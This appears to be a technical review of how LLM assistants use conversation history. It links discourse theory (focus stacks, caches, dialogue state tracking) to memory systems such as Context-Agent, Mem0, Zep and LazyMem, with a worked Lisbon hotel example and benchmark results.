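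Reminding a model of a rule does damage once the rule is out of date. In 35 test conversations, the user changed or withdrew a rule partway through. The models followed the old rule once when they had only the plain history, which contained both the old rule and its replacement. They followed it 26 times when the software kept repeating it, and never when the record was updated.

Superseded instructions stay in a transcript next to their replacements, and small models did badly in the secret-code test, where nothing showed which of two conflicting codes was current. In this test the user announced the change, and the models almost always used it correctly from the flat transcript. The results also show that a stored record with one missed update can be much worse than no record. But the test was small and each conversation had only one change, so it doesn't show how models handle a budget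 revised five times.

### Rewriting the conversation as one request

If the model's own earlier answers cause much of the harm, the software can leave them out. Liu and colleagues put a second model, which they call a mediator, between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant receives only that request. The mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model derived from a few examples of failed conversations paired with the complete instruction. One rule is to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

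| GPT-4o-mini, average of four tasks | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 86.9 |
| Conversation as it stands | 53.6 |
| With a summary of the conversation | 54.7 |
| With Mem0, a fact store | 56.5 |
| With the conversation rewritten as one request | 73.9 |

Mem0, a fact store, extracts short statements from a conversation and searches them at each question. It gained 3 points here, while rewriting the request gained 20. Rewriting gained 24 points with GPT-5.2 and 21 with DeepSeek V3.2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mem0, whose main use is finding facts in histories too long to send. In these short conversations, the model already had every fact. The difficulty was separating the user's requirements from the model's own guesses, which the rewritten request did by dropping the guesses.

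Better training works on this benchmark, where the user has revealed everything by the last message. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method by which models teach themselves to handle split maths problems. It recovered 75 to 100 percent of the loss, and all but the smallest model kept their ability on single requests. The improvement also carried over to other kinds of task with little extra training. Liu and colleagues argue that better training alone cannot solve the problem because users leave out information that no model could recover, which is true of many real conversations.

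These failures give some support to premise 3 of the argument for structure. A flat transcript does not mark that a number in the assistant's second reply was a guess the user never confirmed. A real user might object to the guess, which the simulated users never did. But marking the guess would not require a stored structure. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. Software could do the same with one extra request.

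A reminder at the end of the history keeps the prompt cache intact but leaves the old answers where the model can read them. Consolidation removes those answers by starting afresh from a rewritten request. This gives up the cache, but that matters little while the conversation is short. Consolidation can also remove something useful, as it did in the Python tasks. If the mediator misinterprets the user when rewriting the request, the assistant receives the mistake and cannot see the user's original words.

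## How a conversation is organised

Rewriting a conversation as one request works when the user wants one thing. In a longer conversation, a user usually wants several things, and may drop one and come back to it later. Premise 3 is that conversations are organised in this way and that a flat transcript does not mark the organisation. Linguists and computer scientists tried to define this organisation in the 1980s.

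### Segments, purposes and the focus stack

Grosz and Sidner (1986), in *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse*, split the structure of a conversation into three parts. Messages group into *segments*, much as words group into phrases. Each segment has a *purpose*, and the purposes are related to one another. At any moment, certain people, objects and purposes are also *in focus*. (This has nothing to do with the attention operation inside a language model.)

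In one of their examples, an expert tells an apprentice to remove a flywheel. The apprentice can't find the second of two screws, asks for a better tool, and then has trouble pulling the wheel off. Each problem opens a segment with its own purpose. Removing the flywheel *dominates* these purposes, because achieving them is part of removing it. Some purposes also have to be achieved before others. For example, the apprentice has to find the screw before a better tool is any use.

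A purpose counts only if the speaker intends the listener to recognise it. Nobody can list all possible purposes in advance, but the listener only has to work out how each new purpose relates to the earlier ones. That can be hard. Grosz and Sidner imagine someone who asks for a trip to Palo Alto, then says that it will last two weeks and that they only fly on TWA. The later remarks are conditions on the trip, although they look like plain information. If the speaker adds that fares go up tomorrow, that changes when the assistant should book but not the trip itself.

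Grosz and Sidner model focus as a *stack*, with the newest item on top. The people, objects and purpose of a subtopic go on the stack when the subtopic opens and come off when it closes, leaving the earlier topic on top again. Towards the end of the flywheel conversation, the expert explains a tool called a wheelpuller and mentions "the screw in the center". The apprentice has just been talking about two other screws, but the wheelpuller is on top of the stack, so its central screw is the first candidate for what the expert means.

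An unrelated interruption also goes on top, but it blocks access to what lies below. In another example, a speaker says that John left the groceries, tells some children to stop what they are doing, and then continues, "and I put them away after he left". "Them" means the groceries, although the speaker mentioned the children more recently. Speakers often mark such moves with *cue phrases*, such as "by the way" to open a digression and "anyway" to return from one.

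The stack holds only the parts of a conversation that are still open, while the hierarchy of purposes covers the whole conversation. *Context-Agent* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites the stack as the reason for storing a conversation as a topic tree, but a stored history is closer to the hierarchy of purposes. Grosz and Sidner point out that purposes need not form a tree, since one purpose can serve several others.

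The theory rests mostly on close analysis of examples. Grosz and Sidner found very little research on whether people agree about where segments begin. The linguist William Mann told them that he had asked several people to divide up the same dialogues, and that they did so in roughly the same way but disagreed about the utterances at the boundaries.

*Rhetorical Structure Theory* (Mann and Thompson, 1988) describes text through the relations between its parts. Each stretch has a central part, the nucleus, and satellites that relate to it (Mann, 1984, *Discourse Structures for Text Generation*). In "Take the tram, because the hill is steep", the advice is the nucleus and the reason is the satellite. Grosz and Sidner consider such relations useful for analysis but argue that a listener can understand a conversation without identifying them. The relations are also less useful for choosing what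 to send to a model, because they mainly connect neighbouring stretches of text, while in the difficult cases a new message relates to something much earlier.

### Walker's cache

The main objection to the stack comes from *Limited Attention and Discourse Structure* (Walker, 1995). A stack can grow without limit and keeps an open topic ready however long the interruption lasts, but human memory is limited. Walker replaces the stack with a small *cache* that holds two or three sentences, or about seven propositions. (This cache is a model of human memory, unrelated to the KV cache.) New material pushes older material into long-term memory, and listeners can retrieve the older material with some effort if something in the conversation reminds them of it.

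Walker's evidence includes a call to a radio programme about personal finance. The caller says that his daughter is working, the host asks his name, he answers "Hank", and the host tells him to go ahead. The caller continues with "as well as her uh husband", which makes sense at once. Walker then added two lines in which the host checks the spelling of "Hank". In Walker's own judgement, the same continuation is difficult or impossible to understand with these lines added. The stack treats both versions alike, because in both the interruption ends and the daughter's job is on top again.

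In another call, the host advises a woman to spread her money around instead of keeping it all in six-month certificates. They talk about retirement, and then the host returns to the certificates and repeats both the advice and the fact that hers are all six-month ones. This repetition would be pointless if returning to the topic made the earlier discussion fully available again. Walker argues that the facts had left the cache and the host was putting them back.

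Speakers sometimes return to an old segment and use a pronoun straight away, which had been a main argument for the stack. Walker found 21 such cases in the literature. In 17 of them, the pronoun and its verb fitted only one person or thing. For example, if only one of the men under discussion had been riding a bike, "he rode" is enough to identify him. Repeated information settled two more cases, and in the last two the other candidate had never been prominent. Listeners could therefore have recalled the right person or thing without a stack. Walker warns that 21 cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and proposes reaction-time experiments to test the idea.

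The two models differ most when a speaker returns to an old topic.

| Situation | Stack | Cache |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a short interruption | The old topic is on top again, and a pronoun is enough | The old topic is probably still in the cache, and a pronoun is enough |
| Return after a long interruption | The same as after a short one | The listener has to recall the topic, which takes effort and needs a good reminder |
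| Return to a topic that had closed | The topic is off the stack, and the speaker has to introduce it again | The topic stays available until something else displaces it |
| Speaker repeats known facts on returning | The repetition has no function | The repetition refreshes the cache or helps recall |

Walker accepts that a conversation is organised by a hierarchy of purposes and disagrees only about how people remember it. *Centering, Anaphora Resolution, and Discourse Structure*, a later paper on the cache, adds that focus changes gradually and follows the purposes only loosely. If this is right, people can follow a conversation with a small memory and good reminders, which is more like searching a transcript than keeping a tree.

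An assistant differs from both kinds of listener because, with full history, it receives every word and has to choose what is relevant rather than remember what was said. Its user can also see the earlier messages on the screen, and so may write "book the second one" without the reminder a speaker would have to give.

### Slots and commitments

Early dialogue systems could not work out the state of a conversation from its transcript, so engineers gave them an explicit record of it. Wei (2026), in *A Context Alignment Pre-processor for Enhancing the Coherence of Human-LLM Dialog*, describes the usual method, *dialogue state tracking*. After each message, the system updates its estimate of what the user wants and fills in a set of fixed *slots*. For a hotel booking, these might be the city, the number of nights and the budget. If the user raises the budget, the system overwrites the old figure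 so that it cannot cause errors later. Some systems also recorded commitments that both sides considered settled, such as an offer the user had accepted.

Wei notes that this approach suits narrow tasks, such as booking tickets or answering questions about the weather. In open-ended conversation, what the user wants changes as they talk, and nobody can define the slots beforehand. Engineers also had to design new slots for each subject, and usually had to collect labelled conversations to train the system. An *end-to-end* language model produces the reply directly from the transcript and needs neither the slots nor the labels, so general assistants could do without the explicit state. The transcript still contains everything that would have gone into the slots, but the model has to work out the current values again for every reply, and nobody can check them before it answers.

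Wei proposes software that compares each new message with the recent ones before the model replies, and asks the user what they mean if the messages differ too much. Wei reports no experiments. The check could also interrupt a user whose message clearly returns to an old topic, because that message may have little in common with the recent ones.

### A trip to Lisbon, with a detour to Porto

The following invented conversation has twelve exchanges. In the last one, the user writes, "Back to Lisbon. Which hotel works for us, and what does it cost per night?"

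| Exchange | What happens | Use for the last question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user plans five nights in Lisbon with a partner | Needed |
| 2 | The user sets a budget of €800 for the hotel | Superseded by exchange 6 |
| 3 | The assistant lists three hotels with prices for the whole stay: Alfama (€780, no lift), Baixa (€940, lift) and Belém (€1,150, lift) | Needed |
| 4 | The user asks whether the partner needs a visa | Unrelated |
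| 5 | The assistant lists the visa documents, including proof of a hotel booking | Looks relevant |
| 6 | The user raises the Lisbon hotel budget to €1,000 | Needed |
| 7 | The user asks how to get from the airport to Baixa | Looks relevant |
| 8 | The user asks about four nights in Porto instead | Looks relevant |
| 9 | The user sets a budget of €700 for a Porto hotel | Looks relevant |
| 10 | The user says that the partner can't climb stairs, so the Porto hotel needs a lift | Needed |
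| 11 | The assistant compares two Porto hotels, and the user likes neither | Looks relevant |
| 12 | The user returns to Lisbon and asks the question | |

The answer is the Baixa hotel, at €188 per night. An assistant that used the old budget or the Porto budget would conclude that no hotel fits. One that missed the partner's difficulty with stairs would also offer Alfama. One that divided the total by the four nights in Porto would give €235 per night.

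Exchange 10 is the hardest to assign to one plan. The user mentions the partner's difficulty with stairs while talking about Porto, but it will also matter in Lisbon. In Grosz and Sidner's terms, the remark serves the purpose of the whole trip, which dominates both plans. Software that sent only the Lisbon exchanges would omit the remark. A sliding window of the last five exchanges before the question would include it, but would lose the Lisbon hotels, the number of nights and the current budget. A single set of slots would replace the Lisbon budget with the Porto one, unless the software recognised Porto as a separate plan.

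How much the user has to say in exchange 12 depends on the theory. In Grosz and Sidner's, the listener has to infer whether Porto interrupted the Lisbon plan or was a rival to it. If it was an interruption, Lisbon is still on the stack, and "Which hotel works for us?" would be enough once the user had dropped Porto. If it was a rival plan, Lisbon left the stack when Porto came up, and the user has to name Lisbon. In Walker's model, Lisbon has left the cache by then in either case, and the word "Lisbon" brings it back.

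### Can a model work this out from the flat text?

A strong model would probably answer the Lisbon question correctly from the flat transcript. Zhu and Yuan's models almost always followed the newer of two rules, which suggests the raised budget would cause little trouble. But how well models recover the organisation by themselves varies with the kind of conversation.

In *Beyond Continuity*, Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models notice a change of topic. They joined the start of one conversation to the start of another. For each user message, the model had to say whether the message began a new topic and list any relevant earlier messages. At a change of topic, the correct list is empty. Some conversations were made up of factual questions, and others were small talk between people describing their lives. The table gives each model's F1 score for detecting changes,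 from 0 to 1, and the share of changes at which it still listed earlier messages.

| Model | Factual questions: F1 | Old messages kept | Small talk: F1 | Old messages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | under 1% | 0.76 | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | under 1% | 0.70 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | under 1% | 0.71 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | under 1% | 0.62 | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 45% | 0.81 | 100% |
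| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88% | 0.55 | 95% |

On factual questions, the best reasoning models identified the topic boundary almost perfectly from flat text. Those models are now several generations old. The smaller models often recognised a new topic but still selected messages from the old one. Small talk was harder for most of the models, partly because a change of subject there brings fewer new names and keywords. Some of these errors may be reasonable, since a remark about one's parents could continue almost any chat.

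Adding a phrase such as "switching gears" when the topic changed raised every model's F1 score, so the cue phrases that Grosz and Sidner described in human conversation also help language models. Changes that came later in a conversation were harder for most models to detect. But Sinha and colleagues used each source conversation only once per test, so no user returns to an old topic the way the user in the Lisbon example does. They also did not measure whether mistakes in detecting changes led to worse answers.

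Models do less well when they have to map a whole conversation. In *BeDiscovER*, Li and Carenini (2025) gave them three sets of dialogues and asked them to link each message to the earlier one it responds to and name the relation between the two. GPT-5-mini, at high reasoning effort, scored an F1 of 58 to 66 out of 100 for the links alone and 30 to 39 when the relation also had to be right. Small models trained for this task scored 77 to 88 for the links and 60 to 80 with the relation. In *DraDDP* (2026), a test on dialogues with several speakers, GPT-4o scored 78 percent on links, and the general models again did worse than specialised ones.

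These tests measure agreement with an annotation scheme, and a model may use a connection correctly without being able to label it as the annotators did. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) reports that models given a written guide reached acceptable agreement with human labels of school students' discussions. As one would expect, the models had more trouble with subtle topic shifts, implicit connections and remarks that a speaker continued after an interruption.

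Models can do far worse than people at following a long discussion even when its structure is marked. *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on complete discussions from Reddit, Hacker News and Stack Exchange, with a median length of 73,000 tokens. The input stated which comment each reply answered. The models answered multiple-choice questions, such as where a particular chain of replies first turned from one argument to another. They averaged 43.9 percent, compared with 72.4 percent for human readers and 25 percent for guessing. Shuffling the comments lowered the models' average only to 40.4 percent, and the length of a discussion had little effect.

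These discussions are harder to follow than a chat between one user and an assistant because they have many participants and the questions are about how those participants interact. The benchmark is most useful for showing which kind of help works. Pointing out the relevant part of the discussion raised the average to 55.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model in the test, also received different kinds of help on 510 of the questions.

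| Help given to Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| None beyond an instruction to reason step by step | 63.1 |
| The relevant part of the discussion | 66.7 |
| A label on each comment showing how it counts for the question | 81.4 |
| Both | 98.6 |

Telling this model how to interpret what it found helped much more than showing it where to look. In the Lisbon conversation, interpretive labels would mark €800 as no longer the budget and the lift as important in both cities. But the labels in the experiment depended on the question, and software that organises a history during the conversation has to write its labels before the user asks the question.

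## Ways to give the history an explicit structure

Two kinds of design record the structure that a flat transcript does not mark. A topic tree keeps each exchange whole and links it to the earlier exchange it continues, while a fact store such as Mem0 keeps short statements extracted from the exchanges. Both can misfile an exchange or lose part of it.

### How Context-Agent builds a topic tree

Context-Agent, which Hu and colleagues published in April 2026, stores a conversation as a set of trees, one for each topic. Each node holds the text of one exchange, a one-sentence summary, an embedding, and a link to the exchange it continues. If the user explores an alternative within a topic, such as a second destination for the same trip, the tree gets a new branch.

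The software takes the following steps for each new message.

1. A small language model reads the message and the summaries of all the trees. It stays in the current tree, switches to another, or starts a new one.
2. The software computes the message's embedding and finds the most similar exchange in the chosen tree. This is the possible fork point, where a new branch could begin.
3. A simple rule checks whether there is anything to decide. If the similarity is high enough and the matching exchange lies on another branch, or further back on the current one, a small model makes the choice. It can continue the current branch, open a new branch at the matching exchange, or switch to the branch that contains it. In all other cases the current branch continues.
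4. The software sends the answering model the full text of the active path, which runs from the root of the tree to the current exchange. Summaries of all other branches and trees follow.

After the reply, another small model writes the summary of the new exchange, and the software adds the exchange to the tree.

### The Lisbon conversation as a tree

If every decision goes well, the twelve exchanges about Lisbon and Porto form one tree with three branches.

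| Branch | Exchanges | What the model receives at exchange 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | Full text |
| Visa, from exchange 3 | 4, 5 | Summaries |
| Porto, from exchange 1 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | Summaries |

In the final message, the user returns to the subject of Lisbon and asks which hotel works. The message resembles exchange 3, which lists the Lisbon hotels, so the software switches to that branch. The model then has the three hotels, the five nights and both budgets in order, with the Porto prices reduced to a sentence or two.

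The remark about stairs in exchange 10 is on another branch, so the model sees only a summary of it. The answer therefore depends on how the small model worded that summary. "The user's partner cannot climb stairs" is enough to rule out the Alfama hotel. "The user asked for a Porto hotel with a lift" leaves out the reason, and the assistant may then recommend the Alfama hotel, which is the cheapest and fits the budget.

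The small model could also misplace exchange 6, in which the user raises the Lisbon budget, because it closely resembles exchange 2, where the user set the first budget. If the small model opens a new branch there instead of returning to the Lisbon branch, the new budget and the hotel list end up on different branches, and the answering model gets only one of them in full.

Hu and colleagues use intent to separate branches, but they find the fork point by similarity, which fails on vague messages. If the user had left out "Back to Lisbon", the question about hotels might have matched the Porto hotels in exchange 11, and the software would have stayed on the Porto branch. "Book the second one" may not resemble any exchange closely enough to trigger a branch decision. The first step can still place such a message correctly if the two subjects are in different trees, as the hotels and the laptop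 would be.

The line between a new topic and a new branch is therefore important but hard to draw. Hu and colleagues give an example in which the user drops a family trip to Hokkaido in favour of Thailand. They describe this as both a change within the topic of trip planning and the start of a new tree. Later, the user moves from Phuket to Chiang Mai, mentions a seafood allergy, and finally chooses Phuket. The allergy, like the stairs, matters for either destination.

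### What Context-Agent gained

Hu and colleagues wrote their own benchmark because existing ones had short conversations without topic changes. It contains 405 dialogues about everyday planning and coding, each about 10 to 25 exchanges long. Language models drafted the dialogues and human annotators revised them. In each dialogue, the user changes topic several times, revises earlier instructions, and ends with a task that draws on the whole conversation, such as writing a travel memo. Each task has at least three yes-or-no checks, and the score is the average share of checks passed. They compared Context-Agent against using the full history and against using only the last four exchanges.

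| Model | Full history | Last four exchanges | Context-Agent | Reduction in tokens from full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.0 | 55.2 | 88.9 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.3 | 42.8 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 71.5 | 45.1 | 77.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.1 | 44.0 | 71.4 | 45.5 |

The tree scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher than full history while sending about half as much text. In dialogues of 20 exchanges, the extra model calls raised the average response time from 12.5 to 13.5 seconds, or 8 percent. On TopiOCQA, a public set of question-and-answer conversations with topic changes, Llama 3.1 gave the exact expected answer 16.2 percent of the time with the tree, compared with 13.3 percent with full history.

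Hu and colleagues tested each part by removing it on DeepSeek-V3. When they replaced the tree with a search of the flat history for the three or five most similar exchanges, the score fell from 69.3 to 41.5 percent. When they removed the similarity search and let rules alone decide where to branch, it fell to 45.3 percent. The first comparison is unfair to flat search, because three to five exchanges contain much less text than a full path plus summaries. The sliding window of four exchanges scored a similar 42.8 percent, so much of the loss may come from sending too little text. A better test would give flat search as many tokens as the tree uses.

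The results also call for caution because the benchmark's designers built it around the topic changes that their system handles. They switched off reasoning in all four models, though the best reasoning models can often detect a change of topic without help. Even the longest group of conversations averaged under 13,000 tokens with full history, about 1 percent of GPT-4.1's window, so the test provides little evidence about long conversations.

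The tree also did not stop the context from growing. These are the average tokens per exchange for GPT-4.1.

| Length of dialogue | Full history | Context-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 exchanges | 4,070 | 2,108 |
| 15 exchanges | 6,382 | 2,894 |
| 20 exchanges | 9,535 | 4,137 |
| 25 exchanges | 12,803 | 6,227 |

Both columns roughly triple. With GLM-4-Plus, the tree's context grew 3.6-fold, compared with 2.9-fold for full history. The tree's context keeps growing because every exchange adds either its full text to the active path or one more sentence to the summaries. Context-Agent halves the growth but sets no limit on it. At the same rate, it would still send about half a million tokens for a conversation that filled a million-token window.

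Halving the tokens may not halve the bill either. The active path comes first in the request, so a provider can cache it while the user stays on one branch. The summaries after it move with each exchange, so they count as new text. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, sending half the history is cheaper than resending all of it from the cache only if less than 3 percent of that half is new.

### Grouping by similarity, and borrowing from other branches

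MemTree, an earlier design, also uses a tree but groups text by topic. *From Isolated Conversations to Hierarchical Schemas* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes nodes that hold text and an embedding at different levels of abstraction. According to the survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), the software moves new text down the tree to nodes with similar content, or starts a new branch if nothing is similar. It then updates the summary in every node above the new text.

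In an example from a slide presentation by Rezazadeh and colleagues, a user says in September that they live in San Francisco and in October that they have moved to Seattle. The similarity of the two statements is 0.60, above the threshold of 0.50, so the software puts them under a common parent. This helps with questions about where the user lives, because the old and new answers are side by side.

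In the Lisbon conversation, the same rule would probably group the budgets of €800, €1,000 and €700 together, and the Lisbon hotels with the Porto ones. The summary above them would have to record which figure belongs to which city. Hu and colleagues criticise MemTree for merging threads that share words but have different purposes. But grouping by similarity could also help here by placing the remark about stairs near the Lisbon hotels with lifts. It also works well for questions about a subject across many conversations. The comparison *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) found that tree-based memories generally performed well, with MemTree strong on LongMemEval, the benchmark of questions about past chats that Chroma also used.

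The newer *ArborMem* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a tree of threads with a search across them. It attaches each exchange to the one it continues, much as Context-Agent does, and gives the model the path of earlier exchanges leading to it. It also extracts facts and records from every exchange and searches these across all branches. The stairs remark could then reach the model as a fact about the partner, even while the conversation is on the Lisbon branch. ArborMem also limits the total text it sends. If a path is too long, it keeps only the last four exchanges in full and replaces the rest with summaries.

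Lv and colleagues used 50 LongMemEval questions and an open model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to test which parts mattered. Accuracy fell from 82 to 70 percent without the search for the right branch, and to 62 percent without the separate facts. These losses of six and ten questions are too small to rank the two parts with confidence, but the facts contributed at least as much as the tree. On a smaller Qwen3 model, removing the branch search lowered the score by only one question.

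Lv and colleagues also wrote a benchmark for interleaved threads, with 100 questions in 33 conversations. ArborMem scored 81 percent on it, against 76 percent for Mem0, the best of the other systems. They point out that an exchange in their design can have only one parent, although a message may continue two threads at once. A routing error can also affect later updates, because later exchanges may be attached to the misplaced one.

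### From paging to fact stores

The idea of moving parts of a conversation in and out of the model's view goes back to MemGPT, which Charles Packer and colleagues published in 2023. It borrows from operating systems, which keep data in fast memory while a program needs it and leave the rest on disk. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes how MemGPT works. The model's context window serves as fast memory and holds the instructions, the recent messages and a set of notes that the model can edit. The complete conversation and other documents are stored outside the window. When the model needs something from them, it calls a function that searches them and copies the result into the window, a process called paging.

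MemGPT keeps the original messages, so it loses nothing in storage, but its weakness is that the model must detect when information is missing. If the early Lisbon exchanges have left the window, the final question should prompt a search for the hotels. The model may not search for a change to the budget, since the €800 in exchange 2 looks like a complete answer.

Mem0 takes that decision away from the answering model, because its software searches the store for every question. It works in four steps.

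1. A language model reads the new exchange, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the conversation. It writes out the facts worth keeping.
2. For each new fact, the software finds the ten most similar facts in the store by comparing embeddings.
3. The language model compares the new fact with these and chooses an operation. It can add the fact, update an existing one, delete one that the new fact contradicts, or change nothing.
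4. When the user asks a question, the software searches the store by similarity and passes the best matches to the answering model with their timestamps. The instructions in Chhikara and colleagues' tests tell the model to prefer the most recent fact if two disagree.

LoCoMo is a benchmark of ten long conversations between two people, with about 200 questions on each. Each conversation is about 26,000 tokens long. In tests, Mem0 stored about 7,000 tokens per conversation and used about 1,800 per question, but sending the whole conversation gave more accurate answers.

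Chhikara and colleagues also tested a version that stores facts as a graph of people, places and things joined by relations such as "lives in". This version marks an outdated relation as invalid instead of deleting it. The graph raised accuracy from 55.5 to 58.1 percent on questions about time, but lowered it from 51.2 to 47.2 percent on questions that combine facts from several sessions.

### The Lisbon conversation as a set of facts

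A fact store keeps facts such as "the partner cannot climb stairs" and "the trip lasts five nights" separately, so no branch can hide them. However, the Lisbon question needs six pieces of information, and three things can go wrong with them.

The extraction may drop the hotel list. The user never stated those prices, and a model asked for important facts may write only that the user is looking at hotels in Lisbon. *LazyMem* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Mem0 on questions about what the assistant had said earlier. Mem0 answered 64 percent correctly, while a plain search of the original messages answered all of them correctly, though there were apparently only 11 questions.

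The update may mishandle the new budget. In the algorithm that Chhikara and colleagues published, the delete operation removes the contradicted fact but does not store the new one. The update operation replaces a fact only if the new one contains more information, and €1,000 contains no more than €800. Software that followed these steps literally would end up with either no Lisbon budget or the old one, though the working program may well handle this better. If the extractor wrote "hotel budget" without naming the city, the Porto figure could also replace the Lisbon one.

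Finally, the search may miss the remark about stairs. "The partner cannot climb stairs" has little in common with a question about hotels and prices, so it may rank below facts that resemble the question more, such as the Porto hotels and the price of the airport train.

### Facts with dates

Zep, a commercial memory service, handles the changed budget by keeping both figures and recording when each applied. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, present it as a memory layer for AI agents, built on a knowledge graph in which each fact links two entities. In the example "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", from Zep's *Context Graph overview*, the entities are Kendra and the shoes, and "loves" is the relation. The graph also records which messages a fact came from.

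*ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes a competing system, explains that Zep stores information at three levels. The lowest holds raw messages, the middle holds entities and facts, and the top holds summaries of groups of related entities. Each fact has four timestamps, which record when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep stored it, and when Zep marked it as expired.

The two pairs differ when the user reports something late. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) calls the time in the world *valid time* and the time in the database *transaction time*. If the user mentions on Friday that their partner injured a knee on Monday, the injury's valid time starts on Monday and its transaction time starts on Friday. Software that stores both can show that the partner was injured on Wednesday and that the assistant could not have known it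 then. In the Lisbon conversation, the two times are the same.

| Fact | True from | True until |
|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon hotel budget is €800 | Exchange 2 | Exchange 6 |
| The Lisbon hotel budget is €1,000 | Exchange 6 | Still true |
| The Porto hotel budget is €700 | Exchange 9 | Still true |

With these dates, the model does not have to work out which Lisbon budget is current. They also help it answer questions about the past, such as what the budget was before the user raised it. A store that overwrites old facts would have lost that earlier figure. The third row shows a limitation. The user has dropped the Porto plan but has not contradicted its budget, so that fact stays open even though it is no longer needed.

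To answer a question, Zep combines similarity search, keyword search and following links in the graph. Following links from the partner could lead to the remark about stairs, if the extractor linked it to the partner rather than to the Porto hotel.

A detailed graph can be large and slow to become searchable. Chhikara and colleagues, whose company competes with Zep, found that Zep's graph took up more than 600,000 tokens per LoCoMo conversation, over 20 times the length of the conversation. They attribute this to summaries at every entity that repeat the facts on the links. Searches often failed right after they added a conversation, but the same searches worked much better several hours later. An assistant could get around this delay by sending the most recent messages in full.

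### Drawing boundaries between events

Several 2026 designs try to lose less information when they save conversations to memory. *HingeMem* (Zhong, Gao and Wang, 2026) builds on research suggesting that people divide experience into events and remember best what happens at the boundaries. The system ends a segment when the person, time, place or topic changes. It stores each segment as one record, which links the people, times, places and topics in it and includes a short description and the reason for the boundary. If two records share more than 80 percent of these elements, the system merges them.

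For each question, a language model decides which elements to search for and how much to retrieve. A question such as "How many meetings have we had?" needs nearly every relevant record, so the software keeps adding records until their match scores level off. A question about one fact needs only the best matches, so the software keeps records that score above 80 percent of the highest score. For yes-or-no questions, a few pieces of evidence are enough.

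Zhong and colleagues tested the parts of their system on LoCoMo. They scored answers with F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the words of an answer match the reference. Searching plain text scored 44.6, and searching the event records scored 57.4. Adding the index of elements, better ranking and an adaptive amount of retrieval raised the score to 63.9. Most of the gain came from how the system cut and described the conversation. They did not test the system on other benchmarks.

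For the Lisbon conversation, HingeMem would probably make separate records of the hotel search, the visa, the new budget, the airport and Porto. The final question asks for one hotel in Lisbon, so the system would search for records about Lisbon hotels and keep only those with the highest scores. The remark about stairs is in the Porto record, which would probably fall below the cutoff. Zhong and colleagues describe no step that marks a record as out of date, so if the search returns both budgets, the model has to choose between them by their times.

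### Giving each fact typed fields

*DimMem* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps short statements, as Mem0 does, but stores several fields with each. A record has a type (a fact, an event or a lasting trait of the user), a time, a place, a reason, a purpose and keywords. Fields stay empty if the conversation gives no value. The software splits each question into the same fields, then combines keyword search, similarity search and field matching. For a question about something that happened after March, it can exclude records from February even if their wording is similar.

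The records do not contain the assistant's replies, but each has a pointer to the exchange it came from. When a question seems to be about something the assistant said, the software uses the pointers to fetch the original replies. On LongMemEval it did this for 61 of the 500 questions, including 55 of the 56 that needed it. Accuracy on those 56 questions rose by 48 points.

Qiu and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which ones affected accuracy, with GPT-4.1-mini as the model.

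| Version | LongMemEval (percent) | LoCoMo (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| Without reason and purpose | 77.0 | 80.6 |
| Without matching on fields | 75.2 | 79.9 |
| Plain statements without fields | 69.6 | 71.0 |

The reason and purpose fields barely mattered. The large drop in the last row has different causes on the two benchmarks. On LongMemEval, about 31 of the net loss of 43 correct answers came from questions about the assistant's own replies. On LoCoMo, the drop was largest for questions about time and questions that combine several facts, which the fields are meant to help answer.

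In the Lisbon conversation, the fields would separate the two cities' budgets, and a later budget can replace an earlier one of the same type. The place field could make the remark about stairs harder to find. If the extractor files the remark as an event in Porto, a search for Lisbon ranks it lower, but if it files the remark as a lasting trait of the partner, the place can stay empty. The software may also miss the hotel list, because "Which hotel works for us?" does not mention the assistant, whose reply contains the answer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the system depends on extracting facts and interpreting questions correctly, and that other subjects may need other fields.

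### Keeping the messages and processing them later

All these systems discard or reword something before they know the question. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory Shot for Long-Term Dialogue* that extracted text also tends to weaken information in the original messages, such as who was speaking and how neighbouring messages relate. They compared ways of preparing LoCoMo conversations for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. A plain search of the text took 2 seconds to set up and answered 70.4 percent of the questions correctly. Four systems that build text memories took between 439 and 1,203 seconds and scored between 57.8 and 76.2 percent, and only one was clearly more accurate than plain search. *Memory in the LLM Era* likewise concludes that a memory system should keep the raw messages and use them in the final answer.

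LazyMem goes furthest in this direction. Yu and colleagues store every message unchanged and do all the work when the user asks a question.

1. The software searches the stored messages by keywords and by similarity, and keeps the 50 best.
2. It adds the two messages before and after each one, because a remark like "that one is too expensive" makes no sense alone.
3. It splits the result into windows of at most eight messages. A small model reads each window together with the question, drops the irrelevant messages and shortens the rest to what the question needs.
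4. The answering model receives the shortened messages in their original order.

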